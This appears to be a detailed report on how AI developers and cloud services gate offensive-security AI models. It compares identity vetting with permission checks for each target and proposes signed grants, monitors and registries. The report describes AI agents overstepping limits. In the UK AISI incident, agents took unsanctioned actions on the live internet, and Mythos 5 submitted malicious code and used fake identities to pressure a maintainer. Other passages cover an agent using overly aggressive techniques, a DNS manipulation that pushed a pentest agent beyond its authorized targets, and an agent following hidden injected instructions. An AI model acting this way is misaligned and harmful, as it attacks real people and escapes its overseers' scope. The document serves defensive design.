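### OpenAI's two tiers

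OpenAI's Daybreak has a similar structure. Blue is for defensive work such as reviewing code, analyzing malware and checking that patches work, and OpenAI recommends that most security teams start with it. Red adds penetration testing, red teaming and exploit development. Individuals can apply for Blue if they are at least 18, have a paid plan, verify their identity and sign in with a physical security key. Red is open only to organizations, with exceptions for a few individuals.

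Approval for a tier does not give access to every model in it. On the newest general models, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, only Red users get fewer refusals, and Blue users have the same safeguards as everyone else. Red organizations can also use GPT-5.6 Cyber, which OpenAI trained for security work. They need separate approval for the stronger GPT-6 Cyber, which came out in November 2026.

Even then, the ordinary safeguards apply until someone enables the relaxed ones. An administrator first grants Daybreak to particular employees or projects. In Codex, OpenAI's programming tool, the user must then turn on a switch before making a request. Software that sends requests directly to OpenAI can include a similar setting, and some newer models apply the ordinary safeguards if it is missing. This makes employees less likely to use the relaxed safeguards by accident. But the setting only lets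 a user choose standard, Blue or Red, so it can't be used to state which server a request concerns or who permitted the test.

*Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) describes an internal test of how much the tiers affect the rate at which OpenAI's models respond to advanced requests, such as requests for chains of exploits or ways around a login.

| Model and access | Advanced requests completed |
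|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, ordinary safeguards | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Daybreak Blue | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 95.0% |

Blue barely raised the figure because it removes only the filters that OpenAI runs around GPT-5.6 Sol. The model's own training still leads it to refuse requests such as attacking a live system. To avoid those refusals, OpenAI trained a different model and put it behind the Red tier. Blue may still help a great deal with the defensive work it is meant for, which this test didn't cover. The test also counted responses rather than working exploits, and OpenAI doesn't report how many requests it included. But the gap between 2% and 95% is so wide that these details hardly affect the conclusion that Red approval opens up a kind of help the general model almost never gives.

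OpenAI uses a form to decide who gets that approval. The form asks an organization to identify itself, name a main contact, describe its relationship with OpenAI and explain its professional use of the program, and it ends with legal terms and attestations. Reviewers may ask for more information, including about the organization's security expertise. Unlike Anthropic, OpenAI does not publish a list of the proof it accepts from each kind of applicant. In *Request Daybreak Access*, OpenAI tells applicants that it does not expect these measures to prevent all misuse.

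OpenAI lets members test systems they don't own only if they are "explicitly authorized to test or analyze them", and its abuse policy forbids work that goes beyond the authorization granted. Members are responsible for staying within those limits, and the published process has no step where they show OpenAI the system owner's permission.

The same is true when a security company uses the models in its work for clients. OpenAI's partner program for this includes Accenture, IBM and the testing firm NCC Group. According to OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026), partners set the boundaries of each job with the client, who never gets direct access to the model. This is sensible because the
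partner and the client know the most about the job, but OpenAI relies on the partner to make sure that whoever agrees to the boundaries has the authority to do so.

GPT-6 Cyber adds another kind of safeguard. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* describes the model as trained to stay "within the scope that researchers set". This training could keep an AI agent that is testing the web server from entering the payroll system on its own initiative. It would not help if the researcher had included the payroll system in the scope without permission, because the model follows the scope the researcher gives it.

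### What the programs check and what they take on trust

Anthropic's requirements are more detailed, so the next table sorts the facts behind a request by how Anthropic can establish them for Red Team Access.

| Fact | What the applicant provides | How Anthropic can confirm it |
|---|---|---|
| The person applying is who they claim to be | Government photo ID, sometimes a live selfie | Outside source |
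| The organization exists | Legal name, address, registration number | Outside source |
| The firm has standing in the field | Accreditation, membership or credit for finding a flaw | Outside source |
| The testers are qualified | Certifications | Outside source, if the issuer has a directory |
| A small firm has done recent work | Redacted contract or report, or a client reference | Partly, depending on what the firm has redacted |
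| The organization's accounts and devices are secure | Self-attestation | Mostly the applicant's word |
| Someone with authority approves each test in advance | Self-attestation, from in-house and government teams | The applicant's word |
| The client owns the target | Nothing | Not checked |
| The person who gave permission was entitled to | Nothing | Not checked |
| This request falls within the permitted targets and dates | Nothing | Not checked |

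Almost everything Anthropic can confirm independently is about the applicant. It has either a general promise or nothing to support the facts about the target, which are at the bottom of the table. OpenAI describes a similar process in less detail, with an identity check, a review of the organization and its intended use, and legal attestations. Both programs verify users and organizations but rely on the user's word that they have permission for each target.

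Anthropic does require customers who reach Claude through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud to prove that they administer the cloud account sending the requests, by running a command in it. The guide describes no similar check that the customer controls the server that an exploit would attack.

The companies had understandable reasons to begin with identity. One check of a passport or a business register can cover thousands of requests, and OpenAI wants objective criteria that it can automate. Permission changes with every job, and the evidence for it is often in a confidential contract between two other parties. An identity check also helps even without proof of permission. If few criminals can pass it, a request from an approved user is much less likely to be malicious, as with the credential in the earlier made-up example. A firm that has given its registered name and its administrator's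 passport also has more to lose by breaking the rules than an anonymous user.

Vetting can't do much to stop a genuine professional from exceeding what a client allowed, or to prevent an honest mistake about who can give permission. Coalfire could have given the confirmation Anthropic asks for in good faith about the Iowa courthouse, and the sheriff would still have disputed it.

### Other developers and biology

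Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) described the leading AI laboratories as converging on selective access, but its examples were the two programs described here. Google's position is less clear. In April 2025 it offered Sec-Gemini v1, an experimental security model, to selected organizations and professionals for research. This is closer to choosing testers for one model than to running a tiered program with published requirements.

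Anthropic keeps its biology safeguards in place in every tier of the Cyber Verification Program, so approval for security work does not unlock help with dangerous biology. OpenAI announced a separate scheme for biologists, the Life Science Research Special Access Program, when it released GPT-5 in August 2025. The program offered a less restricted model to institutions in fields such as biodefense, once OpenAI had vetted their purpose and their biosafety and security controls. Vetting the institution is more natural in biology than in security testing. A retailer can permit an attack on its own server, but there is usually no comparable owner whose permission would make it safe to answer a question about how a virus spreads.

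## How could permission be checked for each target and each request?

Neither Anthropic's program nor OpenAI's checks who controls the system that an exploit would attack, but at least one commercial service does. Amazon Web Services (AWS) sells an AI agent for penetration testing, AWS Security Agent, which attacks a public website only after the customer has shown control of the site's domain name. The agent went on general sale on March 31, 2026. According to AWS (2026), it can test systems on AWS, on rival clouds and on customers' own premises.

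### Proving control of a domain

The customer enters the domain and chooses a verification method. AWS's *Enable an application domain for penetration testing* describes two methods for public sites.

One method uses the Domain Name System (DNS), the directory that translates domain names into the numerical addresses of servers. A domain's DNS records can also hold short text. AWS generates a unique string of characters, called a token, and the customer adds it to the domain's records. When the customer selects "Verify", AWS checks that the token is there. If the customer manages the domain in the same AWS account, AWS can add the record itself.

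In the other method, the customer places the token in a file at a fixed location on the web server, and AWS requests that file over an encrypted connection. Both methods work because anyone can read a site's records and public files, but strangers can't normally change them.

Ruiz's firm couldn't pass either check alone, because it can't edit the retailer's records or put files on its server. Someone at the retailer would have to add the token. The token is better evidence than a letter that Ruiz uploads, because it shows that someone with technical control of the target took part.

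A customer who has authorization but can't complete the check may ask AWS for manual verification by opening a support case that describes the business purpose and explains why the test is authorized. AWS's instructions don't list any required documents, so the reliability of manual verification depends on what the support staff ask for.

Verification also covers subdomains automatically. A customer who has proved control of example.com may test billing.example.com and api.example.com without further proof.

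### Why control is not always authority

The token that AWS accepts as proof of ownership proves only that someone could change a DNS record or a file. A junior web administrator can often do both without the authority to permit an attack on the company's systems. An intruder who had broken into the server might also be able to place the file.

A company can also control a name without controlling the machine behind it. A DNS record can point one name to another, so the retailer's api.example.com may lead to a server that a supplier owns and that may hold other customers' data. Covering subdomains automatically makes this worse, because a single proof then applies to every name under example.com, wherever the name leads. Some names point to resources that their owners have deleted. AWS has observed attackers scanning for these abandoned records, which can let an outsider take over the subdomain,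 so that a test of it would hit a stranger's machine.

DNS records can change after the check, too. *Researcher Manipulates AWS AI Pentester Beyond Authorized Targets* (2026), from the security research firm IANS, reports that the researcher Richard Fan manipulated DNS records, which undermined the verification process, and got AWS's AI testing agent to test websites he did not control. IANS's advisers recommend confirming ownership again before every target and action, and stopping the agent if a redirect or DNS change takes it outside the authorized systems.

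Fan also found that the agent sometimes used more aggressive techniques than it needed to confirm a flaw. A domain check can't prevent this, because the token doesn't specify which methods the owner accepts. According to AWS's *CreateTargetDomain*, the record that AWS creates for a domain contains the domain name, the verification details, a status and the times of creation and verification. It has no field for the person who gave permission, the permitted methods or the last day of the test.

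### A permission that software can read

A signed grant can include these terms. *From Capability to Assurance in Autonomous Penetration-Testing Harnesses* (Dos Santos, 2026) proposes such a grant for AI penetration-testing agents, with the following fields.

| Field | What it states |
|---|---|
| Issuer | The client key that signed the grant |
| Audience | The installation of the testing software that may use it |
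| Engagement | The job it belongs to |
| Operator | The person or firm running the test |
| Scope | Host names, ranges of addresses and web address prefixes |
| Action ceiling | The most intrusive kind of action and the highest risk allowed |
| Environment | The setting it applies to, such as a practice copy of a site |
| Dates | The start and end of the permission |
| One-time number | A number that helps the software reject a reused copy |

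A program called a harness connects the model to its tools and carries out the actions it proposes. In this design, the harness should admit an action only if the following expression is true:

verify(A, σ, K) ∧ nbf ≤ now ≤ exp ∧ fresh(nonce) ∧ aud(A) = self ∧ (t, a) ⊑ A ∧ (t, a) ⊑ cfg

The symbol ∧ means "and", so an action is allowed only if it meets every condition. The grant A, its signature σ and the issuer's key K must match. The current time must fall between the start (nbf, for "not before") and the end (exp, for "expires"). The one-time number, or nonce, must be unused, and the audience must be this installation of the harness. The target t and the action a must be within (⊑) both the grant and the operator's local settings, cfg. Local settings can narrow the permission but can't widen it. Nothing the model reads or concludes during the test can widen it either.

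The expression does not specify when the one-time number counts as used. If the harness marked it as used after the first action, it would have to refuse every later action, even in a test meant to last a week. A workable version would mark the number as used when it opens a testing session, then apply the other conditions to every action in that session.

The kind of signature also matters. Dos Santos's current software uses a shared secret key. The client combines the grant with the key to produce a short code, and the harness checks the code by repeating the calculation with the same key, so anyone who can check a code can also make one. If Ruiz's firm holds the retailer's key, it could write itself a grant for the payroll system, and nobody could later tell from the code whether the retailer or the firm had written it.

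Dos Santos recommends switching to public-key signatures to avoid this. The harness would then need only the retailer's public key, which can't create grants. Whoever issues or vouches for grants would still have to confirm that the key is the retailer's.

### Four requests under one grant

Suppose the retailer signs a grant for Ruiz that covers the address range 203.0.113.0/28 and staging.example.com, a practice copy of the retailer's website. The grant is valid from December 7 to December 11, 2026, and allows, at most, exploits that don't destroy data. It is intended for the harness at Ruiz's firm, whose local settings match the grant.

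An address of this type has 32 binary digits. The "/28" fixes the first 28 and leaves four free, which gives 2⁴, or 16, addresses, from 203.0.113.0 to 203.0.113.15.

Ruiz asks for the same non-destructive exploit each time, and each row below is a separate attempt with an unused one-time number.

| Request | Signature | Date | Audience | Target and action | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 9, staging.example.com | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass | Admit |
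| December 9, 203.0.113.20 | Pass | Pass | Pass | Fail | Refuse |
| December 12, staging.example.com | Pass | Fail | Pass | Pass | Refuse |
| December 9, staging.example.com, at another firm's harness | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass | Refuse |

The last row shows why the audience field is useful even with a one-time number. Another firm's harness keeps its own list of used numbers, so a copied grant would look new there, but the audience field would still exclude it.

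None of these decisions depends on how convincing Ruiz sounds. The grant can also give its start and end as exact moments, which avoids some of the confusion in the Iowa contract, which set working hours in the wrong time zone. But it has only one start and one end, so to permit tests only at night, the retailer would have to sign a separate grant for each night or agree on an extra field.

The rule enforces the grant's terms even when they are wrong. If an employee typed /24 instead of /28, the grant would cover 256 addresses instead of 16, and the harness would admit the attack on 203.0.113.20. The rule also does not establish that the retailer owns the machines at the addresses it listed.

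### A gap in the software

Dos Santos tested the design in NeuroSploit, dos Santos's own open-source penetration testing harness. The software accepted a valid grant, rejected one that had been altered and one signed with the wrong key, and flagged an expired one. It also dropped a host that the local settings listed but the grant did not cover.

The sixth case failed. When the main target of the test lay outside the grant, the software still scanned it for information and recorded the start of the test as allowed. This happened because the software used the grant to limit the agents' list of hosts but did not check the main target against that list at the start. In the retailer's case, Ruiz could have presented a valid grant, named another shop's website as the main target and got a scan of it. Dos Santos lists checking the main target before the test begins as the first fix the software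 needs.

The tests were also incomplete. Dos Santos lists cases that a harness must refuse, including redirects to other sites, unusual ways of writing an address and DNS changes during a test, but had run only some of them. The failure that the tests did find is still informative, because the harness scanned the wrong system even though the signature check worked. Dos Santos also reviewed four other research systems for AI penetration testing and found that none claimed to enforce a signed scope, though their code may contain checks that the review did not cover.

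### Limits that depend on earlier actions

The signed grant's rule applies to one action at a time, but some permissions also depend on what the agent has already done. For example, a retailer might allow at most 10,000 requests to its website because more could slow the site down for customers.

David, Guarnieri and Gervais (2026), in *Alignment Contracts for Agentic Security Systems*, define a formal contract that can express such limits. A program called a monitor stands between the agent and the outside world, and it admits an action only if all of these are true:

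1. The target is in scope.
2. The contract allows this kind of action.
3. The contract does not separately forbid it.
4. The action would not exceed any budget, such as a maximum number of requests.
5. Any information the action discloses would go to a permitted recipient.

To check the budget, the monitor adds the amount the new action would use to the amount earlier actions have used, then compares the total with the limit. If the limit is 10,000 and each request counts as 1, an agent that has made 9,999 requests can make only one more.

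Their example is a test of every subdomain of example.com. The contract allows only GET and HEAD requests, which normally read from a site without changing it, and findings may go only to the operator's dashboard. The agent requests a page at api.example.com, which is in scope, but the server redirects it to admin.example-corp.com. The monitor blocks the agent from following the redirect because the new address belongs to a different domain. It also blocks an attempt to submit data to a login page. Another page on the target site contains hidden instructions to send the findings to an outside address. The agent tries to follow them, and the monitor blocks the attempt because neither the address nor the recipient is permitted.

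David and colleagues prove that the actions the monitor admits always satisfy the contract, whatever the model tries to do. Before the agent has done anything, the record contains no violations. Each time the agent proposes an action, the monitor either blocks it, which leaves the record unchanged, or admits it because it passes all five checks, so the record still satisfies the contract. The proof-checking program Lean has confirmed the formal version of the proof.

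The guarantee depends on every relevant action passing through the monitor, and on the monitor receiving a correct description of it. It wouldn't cover requests sent over an unmonitored network connection. What the monitor can check also depends on where it runs. A monitor deep in the operating system can identify the address an agent contacts, but on an encrypted connection it can't tell a GET request from one that submits data.

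The contract format also lacks some things that dos Santos's grant includes. Its proved core has no dates, and it describes a web request by server but not by page, so it can't limit a test to one section of a site. But it handles budgets and disclosure, and it treats domain names more carefully. Before a test, software translates each permitted name into specific addresses, applies a fixed policy to names that lead to other companies, and keeps the result for a set period. This would help with the DNS problems that affect domain checks. A retailer could sign such a contract the same way it would sign a grant, and add the dates.

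Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Intent to Execution Grant*, describe an even narrower form of permission: a grant that covers one fully specified action and works only once. If the agent changes any detail after approval, the grant no longer applies. They tested it with software that handled bank transfers. In each of 100 trials, 32 attempts to use the same grant arrived at once, and exactly one succeeded. Such a grant suits a single high-risk step, such as running an exploit against a live payment system. A client probably wouldn't want to approve thousands of routine requests one by one, but software could approve each one under a broader contract. Wu and colleagues stress that their grant doesn't prove that the evidence behind the approval was true, or that the tool did exactly what the grant described.

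### Proving permission without showing the contract

A signed grant reveals its terms to whoever checks it, which may be a problem for a retailer that doesn't want an AI developer to learn which of its systems are being tested. A zero-knowledge proof is a cryptographic way to show that a statement is true without revealing the information that makes it true. *Cryptographically verifiable authorization for autonomous AI agents* (Llambí-Morillas and Fernández-Fernández, 2026) applies this method to permission.

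In their model, the agent publishes an identifier for itself, fingerprints (hashes) of its request and circumstances, the version of the policy, a one-time number and a time. It keeps the request itself and the details that support its permission private. A valid proof shows that four conditions hold together:

BindPrincipal ∧ BindRequest ∧ BindContext ∧ SatisfyPolicy

The agent holds the secret behind its identifier, the private request and private circumstances each match their published fingerprint, and together these details satisfy the policy. If Ruiz's agent obtained a proof for the web server and then tried to use it for the payroll system, the request's fingerprint would change and the proof would fail.

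Llambí-Morillas and Fernández-Fernández distinguish three kinds of binding that systems often conflate. Binding to identity ties the proof to a particular agent, binding to a request ties it to what the agent asked to do, and binding to execution would tie it to what the software then does. Their method can supply the first two, but the third remains an open problem. A program could get approval for one action and carry out another, or circumstances could change between approval and execution. They suggest trusted hardware or verifiable receipts from the software as possible remedies. A monitor that itself sends each approved action, as in David and colleagues' design, would reduce the risk, provided the agent has no other way to send actions.

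The prototype is only partial. It binds a proof to an agent and a whole plan of action, but not to the circumstances. On a desktop computer, preparing, creating and checking one proof took about 0.72 seconds, including the time to start the programs. At that speed, separate proofs for 10,000 requests would take about two hours. One proof for the whole plan takes much less time, but then something else has to ensure that the agent keeps to the plan.

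For penetration testing, the policy would also need to require the system owner's signature on the private details. None of the four conditions, as stated, requires one, so an agent could invent the details and produce a valid proof about them.

### Why the gate sits outside the model

In all of these designs, ordinary software makes the final decision, even if a model proposes the action. One reason is that text from the target can mislead a model, as in the example of the hidden instructions. Another is that a model may go beyond its task without anyone telling it to.

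This happened in July 2026 at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. Its staff were running a hacking exercise in which agents had to find a protected piece of data on a simulated network. According to UK AISI's *Incident Report*, the institute had given the agents internet access so they could download tools, and had switched off the developers' filters against misuse. On July 28, security staff noticed data leaving through Tor, a network that hides the origin of traffic.

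The institute had run the exercise 122 times with seven models. In ten of those runs, it found 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5's actions occurred in nine of its 43 runs. In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real open-source project and created fake identities to press a maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and the institute found no resulting real-world harm.

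Several things contributed. The exercise was hard, and in some runs a mistake in the prompt made it seem impossible to solve within the intended scope. Nobody had told the agents not to use the internet against real people. But the institute doesn't think the mistake fully explains the behavior, because some agents did the same thing even when they had the information they needed.

Researchers at the institute later recreated the exercise in simulation. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, found that the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was targeting were part of the simulation. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in models from other developers. A gate that relied only on the model's own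 answer about whether an action was in scope could therefore have failed, because the model could have answered correctly and attacked shortly afterwards.

UK AISI is now building finer network controls and monitoring that can block actions as they happen. Its *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) concludes that test environments must prevent harm whether or not a model behaves as expected. One way to do this without cutting off the internet is to use contracts like David and colleagues', which let an agent read from a list of approved outside sites but block it from sending anything to them. Such a rule would probably have allowed the downloads and stopped the fake accounts and malicious submissions. Refusing every unlisted address by default would also have blocked Tor.

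### When the answer is text

This kind of gate can control an exploit while the harness is running it. But if the model gives the code to the user as text, the user can run it elsewhere, where no monitor can block it from reaching its target.

AWS's own service does both. Since May 2026, according to AWS (2026), it has supplied a ready-to-run script for each flaw that its agent confirms. The customer's security team downloads the script, fills in some settings and runs it to check that the flaw is real and, later, that a repair worked. But the domain check limits only where the agent attacks, so it doesn't cover a downloaded script. NeuroSploit also produces such scripts. In one test against a public practice site, it reported 27 flaws and created 32 scripts to demonstrate them.

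The danger depends on where the flaw is. If the retailer's own programmers wrote the faulty code, a script that exploits it will probably work nowhere else. If the flaw is in a popular web server program, the same exploit may work against every unpatched copy. Suppose 20,000 organizations run the vulnerable version. The retailer can give permission for its own server, but the code Ruiz receives would also work against the other 19,999 organizations.

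Nobody can give consent for all 20,000. The company that makes the program doesn't own its customers' servers, and an open-source program may have hundreds of contributors and no company behind it. But a researcher can install the program on a spare computer and attack it there, usually without needing any other system owner's permission, and much legitimate security research is done this way.

A thief can also set up a copy of the program on a rented server, pass a domain check, and sign a grant for that server. The permission is genuine and every field in the grant can be true, but the resulting exploit will also open the retailer's server. For code of this kind, permission to attack one target is weak evidence of where the user will run it.

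A restriction written into the code can't reliably tie it to its target. If the model writes an exploit that runs only against an approved address, the user can edit the text to remove that restriction, or ask another model to do so.

### Returning the result without the code

A more promising approach is to keep the exploit inside an environment that the provider controls. The user names the software to test, the model writes an exploit and runs it against a copy, and the user learns whether it worked. AWS's Continuum, which now includes the company's penetration testing agent, comes close to this. It tries exploits in an isolated sandbox to confirm which flaws are real, then sends patches to the customer's programmers. It is less strict, however, because it also gives the customer steps for reproducing the attack.

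A strict version would meet many defenders' needs. A company with 300 reported flaws mainly wants to know which ones an attacker could use and how to repair them. If the company wants proof, the provider could return evidence that the attack worked instead of the code. For one common type of website flaw, for example, NeuroSploit accepts a finding only if the attack makes a browser run a harmless marker that the harness chose in advance. A provider could show the customer that the marker had appeared and withhold the attack code.

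The result can still help an attacker. A programmer needs to know where a flaw is to repair it, but a precise description or a patch gives a skilled attacker a good start on rebuilding the exploit. An attacker might also use the verdicts alone to decide which flaws are worth more work. A provider can reduce this risk by returning less detail, but that also makes the result less useful to the defender.

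A sandbox also can't reproduce every system. A hospital's network may contain old equipment that the provider doesn't have, and a red team testing whether the hospital's staff would notice an attack has to attack the real network. The provider could run the exploit remotely through a gate, so that the user never receives the file. But the exploit still has to reach the target, and whoever controls the target may be able to record it. That is a serious problem if the target is the thief's rented copy, though of little concern if it is the retailer's server, because the retailer already has a legitimate interest in the flaw. For widely used software, the provider would therefore have to control the target as well as the model, and keep the traffic between them from the user.

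Most of Ruiz's ordinary work could fit within these limits. The harness could run the exploit against the retailer's practice site under a signed grant, return evidence of the flaw and delete the code. Some risk of copying would remain because the retailer would control the server that received the attack, but Ruiz would not need a file that works on thousands of other machines. People who develop exploits for a living, or who have to adapt one to unusual equipment, would still need the code itself. For them, an AI developer has to rely on evidence about the user, such as identity, professional record and past conduct, because no single system owner can authorize everything the code can do.

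## Who could keep the registry or sign the permissions?

Somebody has to confirm that the key behind a grant belongs to the retailer, and researchers need somebody to vouch for them when no single system owner can authorize their work. A signing authority could confirm the key's owner. A registry, a maintained list of verified people, organizations or permissions that others can consult, could help with both tasks.

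The table compares five possible authorities.

| Candidate | What it is placed to know | What it gains from yes or no | Whom it tends to exclude | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI developer | Who the user is and what they ask for | Yes brings revenue, no avoids blame for misuse | People without a company or a paper record | Anthropic's and OpenAI's programs |
| System owner | Permission and scope | Yes gets flaws found, no avoids disruption and embarrassment | Researchers without a client | Letters of authorization, bug bounties |
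| Accreditation body | Who a firm is and how skilled it is | Yes brings fees, no protects the badge's reputation | New firms and individuals | CREST |
| Government | Legal identity, and permission for its own systems | Yes helps national defense, no keeps tools from adversaries | Foreigners | Registration for controlled drugs |
| Shared registry | Identity, past reviews and revocations | Depends on who pays for it | Anyone it rejects, at every developer | SecureDNA's exemption certificates |

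### Developers and system owners

An AI developer can examine a user's documents, monitor their requests and cut off access at once. But it has conflicting interests, and it may have to vet a security company that competes with its own products. Anthropic keeps the right to narrow or withdraw access "in our sole discretion" if it sees activity that violates its policies. A rejected applicant can reapply, but the company's guide mentions no appeal to anyone outside the company.

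OpenAI passes part of the decision to the security firms in its partner program. OpenAI says their safeguards can include defined testing scopes, logging and human oversight, depending on the job. But clients pay these firms, which gives the firms a reason to accept a client's account of what it owns.

Only the system owner can give the permission itself. The retailer knows which servers it wants Ruiz to attack and on which days, and it has a strong reason to state this accurately, because a mistake could take down its own website. But owners would be poor gatekeepers for security research in general. A software company that disliked bad publicity could block research on its product by refusing to sign, even when the researcher was testing a copy on a spare computer.

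Most owners also lack a signing key that an AI developer would recognize. The retailer could publish one in its domain records, but that would prove only that it controls the domain. Web certificate authorities check some companies' legal names before linking them to a key, but they don't check which employee may permit an attack.

### Accreditation as evidence

When testing firms apply for Red Team Access, Anthropic already relies on listings in outside registries as evidence of their standing.

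| Listing | What it shows |
|---|---|
| CREST accreditation | The industry body has assessed the firm as a provider of security testing |
| CHECK | The UK's National Cyber Security Centre has approved the firm to test government systems |
| FedRAMP 3PAO | A US government program recognizes the firm as an assessor of cloud services |
| Full membership in FIRST, the Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams | The organization runs a recognized team that responds to security incidents |
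| CVE Numbering Authority | The organization may assign reference numbers in the public catalog of software flaws (CVE) |
| Recent CVE credit | The firm helped find a flaw in that catalog |

Only the first three involve judging a firm's ability to assess other people's systems. Many numbering authorities are software makers that number the flaws in their own products. Being listed as one shows that a company handles reports of flaws in an organized way, but it is weak evidence of how the company behaves inside a client's network. Anthropic warns that a matching listing doesn't guarantee approval, so its reviewers can take this into account.

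None of these bodies knows whether a particular client has hired the firm this week. The guide also doesn't describe any way for an accreditation body to tell Anthropic when it expels a member. Without one, Anthropic could keep treating the expelled firm as accredited.

An independent body could run the whole admission process, so that developers didn't have to judge their competitors. It could also hear complaints from clients about testers who exceeded their scope. Professional bodies have the expertise to do this, but they usually depend on fees from the firms they assess. This gives them a short-term financial incentive to admit careless firms, even though doing so makes their accreditation less valuable over time.

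Accreditation also favors firms old and large enough to have it. The separate route for small firms helps Ruiz's employer, but an independent researcher can't enter the Red Team tier, whatever their record.

### The US government as gatekeeper

Anthropic has published little about the US government's part in reviewing applicants for Specialized Access, its highest tier. The guide doesn't name an agency, list the government's criteria, or specify whether officials can veto an applicant or only advise.

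Events in June 2026 show how much power a government can have over access. On June 12, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Anthropic that its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models were subject to export controls. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the order covered foreign governments, companies and individuals, and Sobhan's *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (2026) reported that it applied even to Anthropic's own foreign employees. Officials feared that users could get around the models' safeguards, and Anthropic responded by disabling both models for everyone. GovConWire relayed a report that parts of the National Security Agency lost access to Mythos 5.

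Two weeks later, Lutnick allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners". Wingrove and Metz (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* that about 200 firms had used Mythos through Project Glasswing earlier that month. The Washington Examiner reported in *US releases Anthropic’s Mythos model to companies and agencies after block* that more than 100 institutions, all in the United States, regained access.

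OpenAI was preparing to release GPT-5.6 at the time. At the administration's request, it limited the first preview to government-approved partners. Hiru News reported in *US allows Anthropic to release Mythos AI to trusted US organizations* that OpenAI shared the partners' details with the authorities.

The Commerce Department lifted the controls on June 30. In return, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, cooperate on protocols for future models and report malicious activity to the government. Lutnick kept the power to reimpose the controls. Sobhan reported that some European lawmakers called Washington's power to shut off access a "kill switch".

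A government can check passports and criminal records, knows which companies run the power grid, and can authorize tests of its own systems. Those are good reasons to involve it when an applicant wants to attack critical infrastructure. But it has no special knowledge of whether a private retailer hired Ruiz. The June order also sorted users by nationality rather than by conduct or permission, so it excluded an accredited tester in Germany who had a signed contract.

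The order also had few visible checks. S&P Global (2026) reported that Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told Congress that the order had not gone through a review by other agencies and did not need one. In August the White House finalized a voluntary framework for testing advanced models, but it still hadn't published the framework a month later, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). Anthropic was in a separate dispute with the Pentagon, which had declared the company a supply-chain risk in March. These reports don't show that the dispute influenced the order, but a gatekeeper involved in such disputes will struggle to persuade applicants that its decisions are neutral.

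### Exemptions for DNA orders

Companies that make DNA to order have a similar problem, because a vaccine laboratory and an attacker might request the same sequence from a dangerous virus. SecureDNA, a free system launched in 2022, screens orders against a database of hazards while keeping both the orders and the database secret. *A system capable of verifiably and privately screening global DNA synthesis* (Baum, Berlips and colleagues, 2024) describes its exemption tokens, which let a vetted laboratory order listed sequences that the system would otherwise refuse.

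The authority to issue a token passes down a chain of digital certificates. The SecureDNA Foundation in Switzerland certifies a national biosafety authority, which certifies biosafety officers at institutions. A biosafety officer already decides which dangerous organisms a laboratory may work with, and the token records that decision as a signed list that software can read. The head of the laboratory can then certify its members.

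Baum and colleagues give the example of a laboratory that needs avian influenza to develop a poultry vaccine. The researchers choose the strains from a menu and send the request to their biosafety officer. A basic influenza exemption doesn't cover sequences found only in the most hazardous strains, so the laboratory must request those separately. Once the officer approves, members of the laboratory can have the DNA shipped to its registered address or make it on their own machine.

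Sherman, Romanik Romano and colleagues (2025), in *Analysis of the Security Design, Engineering, and Implementation of the SecureDNA System*, reconstructed the check that follows, partly from the source code:

1. The customer sends the DNA supplier the order, the token and a one-time code from a security device named in the token.
2. The supplier converts the sequences into coded form, with help from separate key servers, and passes them to the database with the token and the code.
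3. The database asks an authentication service whether the code is valid.
4. The database looks for the order among its hazards and, if it finds a match, checks whether the token covers it.
5. The supplier receives the result and accepts or refuses the order.

The system then notifies the head of the laboratory, the biosafety officer and the institution's legal contact. It also counts the hazard matches under each certificate, which can reveal unusual patterns of use.

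This covers all three facts about a request. The security device helps establish who is ordering, the officer's signature supplies the permission, and the list of sequences and the validity dates set the scope. A laboratory can also issue a token for part of its list, but it can't add anything. Retailers have no equivalent of the biosafety officer, whom a higher body has certified to approve this kind of work. The notifications would be easier to copy. If an AI developer notified the retailer's legal department whenever anyone used a grant in the retailer's name, someone there who had never agreed to the test could object.

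The published evidence covers the screening better than the exemptions. Baum and colleagues ran the system on 67 million base pairs of real orders from the United States, Europe and China. It refused 0.41% of the genes, all of them closely related to a listed hazard. Baum and colleagues estimate that fewer than 100 orders a day worldwide would receive a first refusal, which biosafety officers could probably handle. But they do not report how many exemptions officers have issued, how long laboratories waited or whether anyone misused a token.

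Sherman and colleagues found weaknesses in the software around the tokens. SecureDNA's servers could not verify which DNA supplier they were communicating with, so a corrupt server could pose as an honest supplier and get around the limits on database queries. The cause was a login reply that wasn't tied to the particular connection, and version 1.1.0 fixed it. The one-time code also wasn't tied to a particular order, so a corrupt server that received it could use it again. Sherman and colleagues rated the risk of the impersonation attack as low, and SecureDNA's staff told them monitoring would catch it.

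They also call the foundation the "singular root of trust". It creates the first certificate in every chain and ships it inside the software, so replacing a root certificate would require issuing new software to the system's users.

### Registration for controlled drugs

The United States has a much older registry for dangerous goods with legitimate uses. Under the Controlled Substances Act of 1970, those who make, distribute or dispense controlled drugs must generally register with the federal Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA). A doctor first needs state authority to practice and to handle the drugs. The DEA registration then specifies which classes of drug the doctor may handle, and the doctor normally has to renew it every three years. A company with several warehouses needs a separate registration for each.

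A doctor's registration does not authorize any particular sale. The patient also needs a prescription, and the pharmacist shares legal responsibility for making sure it has a legitimate medical purpose. In Ruiz's case, the AI developer's approval is like the doctor's registration, and the retailer's grant is like the prescription. Today's trusted access programs check only the developer's approval.

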